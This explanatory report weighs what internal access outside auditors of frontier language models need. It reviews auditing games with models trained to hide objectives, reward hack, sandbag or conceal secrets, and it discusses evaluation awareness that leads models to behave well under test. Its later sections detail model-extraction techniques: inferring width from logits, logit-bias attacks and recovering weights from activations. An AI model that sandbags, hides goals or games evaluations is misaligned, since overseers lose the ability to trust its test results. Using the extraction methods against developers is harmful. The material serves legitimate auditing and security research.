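The best-known auditing game is from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored during training (reward hacking) and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth had only API access.

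The game doesn't isolate the effect of white-box access, because the teams with the weights could also search the training data. Only one team worked without the weights, and it could have failed for other reasons, such as less skill or worse luck.

Later experiments tested the tools separately. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use secret information while denying they had it. One gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one tailored its answers to the user's gender. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret with help from different tools.

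The most effective tools were black-box. In prefilling, the auditor writes the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues it. In user persona sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, which may avoid the effect of training that taught only the assistant to keep the secret. These methods uncovered more than 90% of the secrets in the instruction and gender experiments but did less well on the secret word.

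White-box tools also helped, but less. The researchers used sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into token scores as if it were the last layer. With these tools, the auditor generally guessed the secret better than from the transcript alone. The tools worked less well when the auditor asked for the secret directly, because a model can refuse without its activations representing the secret. Researchers therefore have to find prompts that make the model use the secret.

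White-box methods did better in an earlier draft of the paper. The word and gender models in that draft were trained on almost nothing except the secret, which biased their activations towards it and made the white-box tools what Cywiński and colleagues call "unrealistically effective" on the secret word. For the revised version, they mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat, and black-box methods performed better in every setting. Anyone who cites this paper in support of internal access should check which version they are reading.

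### A benchmark with 56 altered models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison on a much larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour and training methods.

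The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. After each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool available besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user persona sampling or raw text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
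| Prefilling, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| User persona sampling, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Raw text completion, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools gave mixed results. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. Steering towards honesty hurt performance most, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

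White-box tools can still help in individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation only when the conversation turned to particular laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance, which prompted it to ask about policy, and it succeeded in 8 of 16. With a tool that describes activations in words, it succeeded in 14. But with prefilling and a second model's help, it succeeded in 15 without any access to internals.

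The agent may be a large part of the problem. On a model that cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the sparse autoencoder returned features about competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool provides good evidence but the agent fails to use it. Much better models than Haiku 4.5 are available in December 2026, and a human interpretability researcher might also have spotted the clue. The benchmark therefore measures what access to internals added for a fairly weak auditor with limited time.

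The results weaken the case for using activations to find hidden behaviours, but they still leave a case for giving outsiders more than a normal account. An ordinary chat product doesn't let users write the opening of the model's answer, generate the user's side of a conversation or remove the chat format. The winning tools are "black-box" in that they return only text, but an outside auditor may still have to negotiate for them. They should be easier to get than activations, and Sheshadri and colleagues' results suggest asking for them first.

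### Training the model as a test

Fine-tuning has a stronger record than reading activations, at least for finding out what a model can do. This ability is important to measure when a model might be sandbagging, or performing below its real ability in a test.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, asked a team from their own collaboration to classify five models as sandbagging or benign. The opposing team had given some of the benign models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages, to cause false alarms.

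In the first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes to the activations. They classified only one model correctly, while random guessing would have gotten two or three right on average. They flagged all three benign models, and the one model they were confident in was sandbagging. Relying on the probes would have improved their predictions somewhat, but the auditors didn't trust them enough. Their distrust was partly justified, because the harmless habits also triggered the probes.

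In the second phase, the auditors could also fine-tune the models, and they got two out of five right. Training on a single correct example sharply raised the scores of the sandbagging model they had previously trusted, which led them to identify it. Such training restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, although the auditors ran out of time to try it in every case. It sometimes raised the scores of benign models as well, so fine-tuning is better at removing sandbagging than at proving it was there.

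The second phase also gave the auditors more time with the same models, so the improvement from one to two can't be attributed entirely to fine-tuning. Taylor and colleagues decline to give any statistical guarantee because they had one team and so few models. The most valuable feature of their comparison is that it includes benign models, since an auditor in a game without them isn't penalized for using a tool that raises false alarms.

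In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's weights or activations reveals what an attacker might later achieve with prompts alone. They took 65 versions of a small Llama model from which they or others had tried to remove hazardous biological knowledge, then tried to recover that knowledge both by making such changes and by prompting. On 64 of the 65, the better of two fine-tuning methods recovered at least as much as the best prompt.

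The researchers then tested a prompt-based attack that AISI had developed and most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as the attack on 60 of the 65 models. So fine-tuning usually gives a cautious estimate of what a future attacker could get out of a model, but not a strict upper limit.

Tampering also modestly improved predictions of the worst outcome from prompts. Predictions based on four prompt-based attacks had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual outcome, compared with 0.83 when the four attacks could include tampering. The share of variation explained (the squared correlation) rose from about 59% to 69%.

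Che and colleagues tested only models derived from one with 8 billion parameters. One of those colleagues, Casper, also led the 2024 paper arguing that black-box audits are inadequate. But their comparison may understate the value of internal access, because two of the five prompt-based attacks used gradients to find their prompts. An auditor with only a chat window would have had weaker attacks to compare with fine-tuning.

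### Checking that the internals supplied the answer

Some tools that seem to read a model's internals may get their answers from another source. The risk is greatest for tools that turn activations into words, because the language model that writes the description was trained on the same internet text as the model under study.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods in which a model describes activations in words. It used questions from earlier evaluations of these methods, such as which currency a country uses. In the control, the describing model received the original text instead of the activations. On Llama, the better method and the control both averaged 64%. On Ministral, another small model, the control scored 68% and the method 61%. The standard tests therefore could not show that either method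 extracted anything from the activations beyond what the input already contained.

A second experiment used facts that only one of the two models had been trained on. The researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained the target model, but not the describing model, on their biographies. If the describing model could extract this information from the target, it should have been able to report the facts, but both methods scored zero on every attribute. When only the describing model had learned the facts, its descriptions contained correct answers 12% to 50% of the time, depending on the method and attribute, even though those answers can't have come from the target.

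Li and colleagues used models of about 8 billion parameters and did not test Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, so their result doesn't refute Anthropic's findings about evaluation awareness. But it does suggest an easy check that outsiders could ask for, which is to give the same describing model the transcript without the activations and see whether its description still includes a suspicion of being evaluated.

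Full access to the weights can also be unnecessary. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, asked GPT-6 Astra to explain small neural networks that predict deaths among simulated stroke patients. The researchers had planted a relationship in some of the networks, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Without tools, Astra could identify the planted relationship from the raw weights only in the smaller networks, and its results became unreliable at 3,457 weights.

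Astra, given a tool for running calculations, recovered the relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, including networks with 38,401 weights. It never reported one in the 21 runs on networks without one. It did equally well when the tool gave it only the networks' predictions. In a separate test, the researchers trained a network on records that missed some deaths among older women farmers. Astra found the affected group in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. Repairing the network was the only task that required the weights, and Astra did worst at it.

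These networks had at most 20 inputs and responded smoothly to changes in them, so an auditor who could run code could map their behaviour quite thoroughly. Liu and Yang's results are therefore good evidence about simple clinical models, and a hospital could reasonably audit one without asking the vendor for the model file. A language model has far too many possible prompts to map this way, so the results provide very little evidence about Claude or GPT.

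### Deciding whether to ask for internals

The kind of access a researcher should request depends mostly on the research question. Someone measuring how often a model does something, or how differently it treats two groups, should ask for more queries. Someone looking for an unknown behaviour should ask for prefilling and raw text completion, with activations as a second source of leads. Fine-tuning is the better request for someone looking for hidden abilities. Activations have the clearest advantage when two cases produce similar outputs, such as a lie and an honest mistake, and the researcher has labelled examples of both.

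An academic who wants to detect familiar lies may need only one late layer's activations, averaged over each answer, and could start by asking for those. This is a much smaller request than "white-box access". It should not be treated as a general rule, though, because in the substituted-answer task the layer nearest the input added almost as much as the one nearest the output.

All these experiments use internals to reach an answer that someone can check. Many academics want to study the internals for their own sake. Extra queries cannot replace activations in that work, so a poor result in an auditing game is no reason to refuse those researchers access.

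It is hard to say whether internal access would add more or less on a frontier model than it did in these experiments. Planting a behaviour through narrow fine-tuning can leave unusually clear traces in the activations, as it did in the first version of the secret-word model, and a fault that arose during ordinary training might be harder to read from them. But none of these comparisons measured what happens when a model recognises the test and behaves well because of it, which is when its outputs are least trustworthy.

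A pilot on open-weight models can settle part of this question before anyone approaches a developer. It should compare text, log-probabilities and a single layer on the same examples, including at least one kind of case that the probe has not seen in training. It should also use more than one model family, because a researcher who had tried only Gemma would have concluded that internals add little, while one who had tried only Mistral would have asked for access to every layer.

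## Working out which kind of access a study needs

A researcher who has run a pilot on an open-weight model can take most of an access request from the pilot's code. The code shows which layers the researcher read, which activations they changed, how many tokens they used and whether they computed gradients. The researcher then has to leave out whatever the question doesn't need and add what is hard to get with a closed model, such as a version that stays available.

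Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* details an experiment described earlier, in which suppressing the model's awareness of being tested made it misbehave more often. Staff carried out three sets of operations, for which an outsider would need very different levels of access.

The least demanding method used only logits. Staff sampled each token from the modified logits z<sub>new</sub> + α(z<sub>new</sub> − z<sub>old</sub>), where z<sub>new</sub> came from Sonnet 4.5 and z<sub>old</sub> from an earlier training snapshot or from Claude Sonnet 4. With α = 1, this exaggerates what changed between the two models. Remarks about being tested then appeared more often, and often earlier in the transcript. An outsider could repeat this with logits from two model versions and control over sampling.

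Staff also made four steering directions from pairs of short prompts. For one, they took the activations at the last token of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for the same prompt with "real" in place of "fictional". The method requires reading activations for eight prompts, then changing activations while the model runs. Suppressing one of the four directions turned a refusal into misaligned behaviour in a scenario about deleting incriminating files.

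The most demanding part was a sparse autoencoder trained on the middle layer of one snapshot. It supplied ten more directions and showed that features for fake or suspicious content had become more active during training. Repeating this part would require activations from a large body of text and from at least two snapshots. An outsider with the same question could reasonably start with the eight prompts and ask for more access only if the results were unclear.

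### Operations, method by method

The table lists what common methods need. "To check" means the researcher can get a result without the operation but needs it to test whether the result is right.

| Method | Read activations | Change activations | Gradients | Fine-tune | Weights, training data, earlier checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Yes | To check | No | No | None |
| Sparse autoencoder training | Yes, on a large body of text | To check | No | No | The output matrix helps to label features |
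| Activation patching | Yes | Yes | No | No | None |
| Steering | Usually, to find a direction | Yes | No | No | None |
| Circuit tracing | Yes, often at every layer | Yes | Usually | No | Details of the architecture, sometimes weights |
| Gradient attribution | Usually | To check | Yes | No | Training data, if the aim is to find influential training examples |
| Comparison of checkpoints | Yes, in each version | To check | No | No | Earlier checkpoints, and training data to explain a change |
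| Training a model to describe activations | Yes | Yes, in a copy | Only within fine-tuning | Yes, a copy | None |

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose a researcher runs the model on "The capital of Peru is" and "The capital of France is", then repeats the France run but replaces the layer 20 vector at "France" with the layer 20 vector at "Peru" from the Peru run. Let M be the logit of "Lima" minus the logit of "Paris". If M is 6 in the Peru run, −6 in the France run and 3 in the patched run, the patch has recovered (3 + 6)/(6 + 6), or 75%, of the difference. That is good evidence that the vector carries the identity of the country. Barez and colleagues warn that this ratio can go above 1 or below 0, and that it becomes hard to interpret when the two original runs give similar values of M.

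Testing every layer this way takes many runs. With 100 layers and 50 token positions, each pair of prompts has 5,000 places to patch. Gradient attribution estimates all 5,000 effects from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, with the same approximation that gradient attacks use to rank token swaps. The estimates can be wrong, so researchers usually check the most promising places by patching them. If the developer refuses to provide gradients, researchers can still do the study by asking for more patched runs.

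Circuit tracing combines several of these operations to find the chain of components that produces an answer. Some versions first train a more readable substitute for each feed-forward step on that step's inputs and outputs, so they need activations from every layer.

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder with read access alone, but can't properly test it. The usual test replaces the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. If the prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction and 7.0 with the activations set to zero, the reconstruction has preserved (7.0 − 2.2)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 96%, of what the layer contributes. A request for access to train a sparse autoencoder should therefore include write access to the activations.

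A study may also need one matrix of weights. Anthropic labelled features partly by finding which output tokens each one promotes, which requires the matrix that converts the final vector into logits. A developer could do the multiplication on its own servers and return the ten highest-scoring tokens for each feature.

Researchers can sometimes use a model's activations without seeing them. Bucknall and Trager point out that a researcher can train a probe without viewing the values it is trained on, and can set part of a model to zero without knowing its previous values. Researchers should therefore specify, for each item in a request, whether the values themselves leave the developer's servers or only the results do. Software that runs researchers' code remotely makes this distinction practical.

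### What researchers use, and what they say they need

Bucknall and Trager's 2023 survey of these requirements is still the best. They started from safety papers published since 2020 by Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and Conjecture, added papers that cited them, and filtered the set to 66. For each paper, they recorded which models the researchers studied, how the researchers reached those models and which forms of access they used.

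Of the 25 interpretability papers, 14 studied models that the researchers or their employer had built and 9 studied open-source models. The other two mixed sources, and none relied on an API alone. Reading and changing activations were the most common internal operations, slightly ahead of working with weights or gradients. Access also depended heavily on the employer. Company researchers used in-house models in 26 of their 37 papers, while academics did so in 1 of their 18.

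These counts show what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Researchers who have the weights on their own machines have no reason to find out whether activations would have been enough. The counts also overstate how common in-house access is, because the sample started from companies' publications.

Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers, two of whom worked mainly on interpretability. Seven, all from academic institutions, said that access strongly influenced which projects they pursued, and some had dropped projects because of it. One interviewee said that for interpretability "you'd need everything", including full code access. Another thought that researchers could trace causes inside a model without knowing the actual numbers. A third used an optimisation algorithm to edit weight matrices and change a model's answers, without ever reading the weights. This researcher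 expected that running the algorithm through a remote service would still reveal details such as the number of layers.

I expect many developers would find the third researcher's request easier to grant than the first's, although both concern weights, because it names the algorithm and so gives the developer something specific to assess.

Some interviewees needed closed models because smaller open ones couldn't do the tasks they wanted to study. One wanted to study how a model keeps track of statements like "let X denote sunflowers". GPT-4 handled these easily, but a 20-billion-parameter open model struggled, so there was little mechanism to find in it. Open-weight models have improved a lot since then, so this example may no longer hold.

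### Three levels of access, and why a study may not fit one

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three things a request should specify: access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three levels, each including the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, training checkpoints, versions without refusal training, raw chain of thought, safety filters on or off | System prompt, broad description of training data, assertions about internal test results, details of safety measures | At least 20 business days |
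| AL2 | Fine-tuning on own data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, safety filters' responses | Descriptions of internal test methods, tool configurations, sampling settings | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, logits, fine-tuning with own loss function, direct access to safety filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days |

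The levels are meant for tests of dangerous capabilities, and they fit interpretability research poorly. Charnock and colleagues class activations as grey-box access, but their grey-box level, AL2, doesn't include them, so a probe study that reads one layer needs AL3. They think companies could already provide AL2, but they describe AL3 as experimental, and as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model. A researcher who asks for "AL3" would also be requesting gradients, safety filters and internal reports, so it is better to fill in the three columns separately.

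Time is often the scarcest of the three. Charnock and colleagues give both "less than a week" and one week as the time outside evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the dates support the shorter figure. The UK AI Security Institute got access to an early snapshot on 22 September 2025, according to Anthropic. Anthropic released the model on 29 September with the institute's findings already in the system card. The institute called its work preliminary.

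Evaluators can run existing tests in a week, but Charnock and colleagues think even three weeks is usually too short to design new methods or repeat failed tests. Interpretability researchers also have to choose layers, train their tools and check them on a model that no outsider has examined, so a few months seems a more realistic minimum. Their study doesn't have to finish before a release, so the developer can schedule it for a quieter period.

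### How much data a study produces

Developers rarely publish their models' dimensions, so these figures assume a model with 100 layers, activation vectors of 16,384 numbers and two bytes per number. For each token, one layer produces 16,384 × 2 = 32,768 bytes, or about 33 kilobytes, and all 100 layers produce about 3.3 megabytes.

For a lie-detection probe, a researcher might average one layer's activations over each answer in 3,000 transcripts. The averages would take up about 98 megabytes. The finished probe has 16,384 weights and one extra number, about the size of a single token's activations at that layer.

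Training a sparse autoencoder might require a billion tokens. The activations for those tokens would take up about 33 terabytes for one layer and about 3.3 petabytes for all 100 layers. The text itself would take up only about 4 gigabytes, at four bytes per token.

A connection of one gigabit per second could move 33 terabytes of activations in about three days, so size alone doesn't rule out an export. But the developer would be sending out a very detailed record of the model's computations, and large collections of activations may help someone reconstruct its weights. A sparse autoencoder's training data must therefore stay with the developer, although a trained probe can be exported. The researcher should plan to train the autoencoder where the model runs and negotiate separately over exporting it. With eight features for every number in the activation vector, the autoencoder would have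 about 4.3 billion weights and take up 8.6 gigabytes. Even the small probe reveals the model's width through its length.

### Asking for too much, or for the wrong thing

Researchers often ask for weights when activations would be enough. Definitions of white-box access contribute to this. *Frontier AI Auditing*, for example, defines it as access to full activations, weights and architecture, so anyone who copies that definition into a request also asks for the weights. Researchers don't need the weights even to change activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes experiments that use hooks, which are temporary functions that run during the computation, to zero, scale, replace or add noise to activations without changing the weights.

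Some studies do need the weights. *Weight Oracles* (2026) concerns language models that read another network's weights directly. The argument for doing this is that activations show only what a model computes on particular inputs, so they can't reveal a hidden behaviour if nobody knows which inputs to try. Someone looking for the eight-token password described earlier might therefore have a good reason to ask for weights. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to test how weights store memories, and said that some of the necessary algebra was equivalent to seeing the weights. A request for weights should explain why no set of inputs would answer the question.

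Another mistake is to request only one checkpoint for a question about training. Researchers can find a feature for test awareness in the final model, but they can't tell from that model alone when the feature appeared or which stage of training strengthened it. For that, they need the same measurements from several checkpoints. They may not need to train a new sparse autoencoder for each one. Anthropic trained one on a single snapshot and confirmed that its accuracy and sparsity held up on others. If an autoencoder doesn't transfer, researchers can train a crosscoder, which learns shared features from two models at once and therefore needs activations from both.

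To explain why a feature appeared, the researcher will probably also need information about how the model was trained. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. After publication, the author learned from several credible sources that the developer hadn't used this method on that model. The developer could have prevented the error by briefly stating which training methods it had used.

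### Compute, engineers and a model that stays put

Access to activations is of little use unless someone pays for the computation to run the model. A standard model with the dimensions above would have roughly 12 × 100 × 16,384², or about 320 billion, weights. Running it takes about two operations per weight per token, so a billion tokens would take about 6.4 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 450 hours, and sixteen such chips would need a little over a day. Computing gradients as well would roughly triple the computation. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token would need less.

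This is manageable for a frontier developer, but a study rarely needs only one run. Barez and colleagues recommend repeating an analysis with different random seeds and settings, because these can change which features a sparse autoencoder finds. The developer must either store the 33 terabytes or run the model again for each attempt, and researchers should state which in their request.

Staff time may be harder to get than chips. Software that serves customers doesn't need to keep activations after using them, so an engineer at the developer may have to write code to save or change them. The engineer also has to answer questions when something breaks. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a dedicated liaison for outside evaluations, as firms in other industries do. A researcher could also ask for a few hours a week from a named engineer.

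Replication requires the same model to remain available. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether numbers are prime, on which the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn both GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can rerun the test on them. To fix this, developers would have to let users specify an exact version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period and give credible assurances that they have done so. Michaelov and colleagues know of no developer that does all this.

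The same weights can produce different activations. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, alters the activations, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* notes. A probe trained at one precision may behave differently at another. Hardware and software versions can also affect activations, and developers of closed models rarely disclose which ones they use. A commercial product adds hidden instructions and filters around the model, so the researcher should ask to run it without them.

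For a university group that wants to test a lie-detection probe, a complete request might read:

- Model: one named version at a fixed numerical precision, without the product's system prompt or filters.
- Read: activations from layer 97 of 100, averaged over each answer, for up to 5,000 transcripts that the group supplies.
- Change: add or subtract the probe's direction at layer 97, for up to 1,000 prompts.
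- Not needed: gradients, fine-tuning, weights, training data or earlier checkpoints.
- Export: the trained probe, its score for each transcript and the model's answers, but no activations.
- Support: enough compute for three complete repetitions, and an engineer for two hours a week.
- Time: four months of access, then two years in which the developer keeps the version and reruns the group's code for anyone who wants to replicate the result.

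## How internal access can leak a model

Under the example request, a trained probe can leave the developer's servers, but the activations stay there for security reasons. Anything a developer sends out might help somebody rebuild the model or get around its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The risk depends on who the attacker is, what they want and how much information the access gives them.

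### Who might take what

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, mapped these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank. They consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They consider state-backed hackers, criminals, competitors and insiders, along with accidents that involve no thief at all. For an interpretability study, the main threats would be:

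| Who | What they could take | How |
|---|---|---|
| A dishonest researcher | Design details, ways around safeguards, and the weights if the arrangement includes a copy | Their own legitimate access |
| A hacker with a researcher's login | Whatever the account can reach | A stolen password or access token |
| A state | The weights, or knowledge of how the developer trained the model | Pressure on a researcher, or an attack on the university's computers |
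| A careless researcher | Anything on the researcher's own machines | A badly configured folder or a file sent to the wrong person |

Related incidents have occurred in other settings. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers copies of its LLaMA model, and the weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. In August 2025 attackers stole access tokens for a chatbot that companies had connected to their Salesforce accounts, and used the tokens to take large volumes of customer data. US prosecutors have charged a former Google employee with stealing trade secrets about the computer systems Google uses to train its models.

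Hurel and colleagues give no example of an outside evaluator stealing a closed model. This is only weak evidence that such theft is unlikely, because very few outsiders have had deep access and companies disclose few incidents.

The weights are the most valuable target, but knowledge of safeguards is much easier to leak. If a researcher used gradients to find a string of text that makes the model ignore its safety training, the string would fit in a text message, and anyone with an ordinary account could use it. A steering direction that suppresses refusals is less useful to a thief because it works only for someone who can change the model's activations.

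### Why logits reveal a model's width

A language model computes its logits as z = Wh, where h is the final vector and the matrix W has one row for each token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h has only a few thousand numbers, the 100,000 logits can't all vary independently.

In a toy model with three tokens and a width of 2, W turns h = (a, b) into the logits (a, b, 2a + b). Three prompts might produce (1, 2, 4), (3, 1, 7) and (2, 2, 6). The third logit is always twice the first plus the second, so every logit vector lies on the same plane in three-dimensional space. An outsider who notices this learns that the width is 2 without seeing h or W.

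For a real model, the outsider builds a matrix Q whose columns are logit vectors from different prompts. The rank of Q is the largest number of columns where none is a combination of the others, and it stops growing when it reaches the model's width. Rounding errors obscure this limit, so the outsider computes the singular values of Q and looks for a sudden drop. These values measure how much the columns vary in each independent direction.

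In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) tested this method on six open models. For five of them, the estimated width was within one dimension of the true value. For GPT-2 Small, they estimated 757 instead of 768, because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same data also reveal most of the information in W. The calculation yields WG, where G is an unknown square matrix. Logits alone can't determine G, because (WG)(G⁻¹h) equals Wh for any invertible G.

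No commercial interface that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned complete logits, so they had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a "logit bias" to tokens of their choice. Adding a large bias B to token i pushes it into the top five, along with a reference token R. The difference between the two tokens' true logits is then z<sub>R</sub> − z<sub>i</sub> = y<sub>R</sub> − y<sub>i</sub> + B, where y is the log-probability the interface returns. For example, if B = 10, y<sub>R</sub> = −3 and y<sub>i</sub> = −1, R's true logit is 8 higher than i's. Each query covers four tokens besides R, so recovering 100,000 logits for one prompt takes 25,000 queries.

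With OpenAI's permission, they tried this on five of its models. OpenAI confirmed all five widths.

| Model | Width | Approximate cost of finding the width | Approximate cost of recovering the output matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate only) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate only) |
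| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate only) |

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness at about the same time. In nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo, they found a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted outputs would push the estimate up. Known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they guessed that gpt-3.5-turbo used about that many for each token. Its total could be much larger if only part of the model runs for each token.

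Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits of their method outweighed the harm, because knowing the width doesn't let a competitor improve its own model. They also found that outsiders can use the method to check whether a developer has replaced a model without announcing it, which should interest anyone trying to replicate a study. The check works because each set of weights confines the logits to its own subspace. If the logits change but the subspace doesn't, the developer has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

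### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to Carlini and colleagues' work, which made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Even without log-probabilities, someone who can set logit biases can recover logits by adjusting the biases until a different token ranks first. Carlini and colleagues' best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times as many as the version that used log-probabilities.

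In June 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* still listed logit bias and the top token's log-probability among the features of OpenAI's interface. A patient user could combine the two to work out any other token's probability.

*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) gives an algorithm that further reduces what is unknown about the output matrix W in models that normalise the final vector before computing logits. Normalisation places those vectors on a sphere, and W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, whose shape contains information about W that the subspace does not. The algorithm needs a lot of data, because an ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknowns and each logit vector supplies only one equation. A model 16,384 wide would require about 134 million complete logit vectors.

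Even a complete output matrix is a small part of a large model. The example model in the previous section had 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and about 320 billion weights. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its output matrix would have 1.6 billion entries, or half a percent of the total. In 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to a second layer.

### Why activations reveal more

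Logits reveal only part of the model's last matrix, because an outsider sees its outputs but not its inputs. Someone who reads activations may see both.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input by an unknown matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d). The input (1, 1) gives the output (3, 2), and the input (1, 2) gives (4, 5). The first numbers in the outputs give a + b = 3 and a + 2b = 4, so b = 1 and a = 2. The second numbers give c + d = 2 and c + 2d = 5, so d = 3 and c = −1. Two pairs are enough to recover the whole matrix here because the inputs are linearly independent. If the second input had been (2, 2), its output would have been (6, 4), which is the first pair doubled and adds no new information.

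If the columns of X are inputs to a weight matrix W and the columns of Y are the matching outputs, then Y = WX and W = YX⁻¹. Recovering a matrix with 16,384 columns requires at least 16,384 independent input-output pairs. Each token of text supplies one pair, so a document of about 12,000 words could be enough.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, did this to two small models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. They studied a type of private computing in which the server does the matrix multiplications and the user's computer does the rest, so the user sees the inputs and outputs of the linear layers. To protect the weights, the server shuffles the numbers in each vector differently every time.

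Li and colleagues got past the shuffling by sending the same prompt repeatedly. Random rounding errors changed the activations slightly each time, but the values were still close enough to match up. The tens of thousands of queries for each model would have cost less than a dollar at commercial prices. The stolen GPT-2 was much worse at predicting text than the original, with a perplexity of 47.9 against 21.1 (lower is better). After at most six minutes of further training, it reached 21.2.

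An interpretability researcher would usually see much less than this. Most probes read the residual stream between layers, so two neighbouring readings are the input and output of an entire layer. That layer includes attention, normalisation and a non-linear function in the feed-forward step, so no single matrix maps its input to its output. The researcher would not see the values between these steps without asking for them.

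Rounding makes the algebra harder too. In the two-by-two example, suppose the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), with outputs (3, 2) and (3.01, 2.03). If the developer rounds the outputs to one decimal place, both become (3, 2). The attacker would then calculate b = 0 instead of 1 and d = 0 instead of 3. Li and colleagues had this problem because their repeated prompts produced nearly identical vectors, so they collected sixteen times the theoretical minimum number of pairs. They also report that accuracy falls as models get larger.

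These obstacles offer less protection against an attacker with a lot of data. Noise averages out over many input-output pairs. The attacker could also skip the algebra and train a replacement for each layer to reproduce its outputs from its inputs. In the example model, each token would provide 16,384 numbers to learn from at every layer, far more than the model's written answers provide.

A study that returns both the vector entering the output matrix and the logits leaving it can leak the matrix, a risk that is particularly easy to overlook. Both values for 16,384 independent tokens are enough to solve for the entire matrix, including the part that logits alone leave unknown. A researcher who needs only one of the two should therefore say so.

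### Choosing the input as well as reading the output

Write access makes extraction easier because the attacker can choose inputs that separate the effects of different unknown weights. A researcher who can insert any vector before a layer and read the result after it can query that layer on its own, as if it were a small model.

Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, used this kind of access to attack the feed-forward step of small image-recognition models. In this step, each hidden neuron j multiplies the input by a row of weights w<sub>j</sub> and applies a smooth function to the result. Each output's curvature with respect to the input is therefore a weighted sum of the matrices w<sub>j</sub>w<sub>j</sub>ᵀ. Different outputs weight the same matrices differently, and factoring these sums reveals the direction of each w<sub>j</sub>.

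They measured the bending by moving the input slightly in various directions, which took 2d² + 1 queries for an input of d numbers, or 8,193 queries on their models. The directions they recovered had an average cosine similarity above 0.91 with the true ones (1 would be a perfect match). After they fitted the step's remaining weights and put their copy into the original model, the model gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of images. For an input of 16,384 numbers, the measurement would take about 537 million queries.

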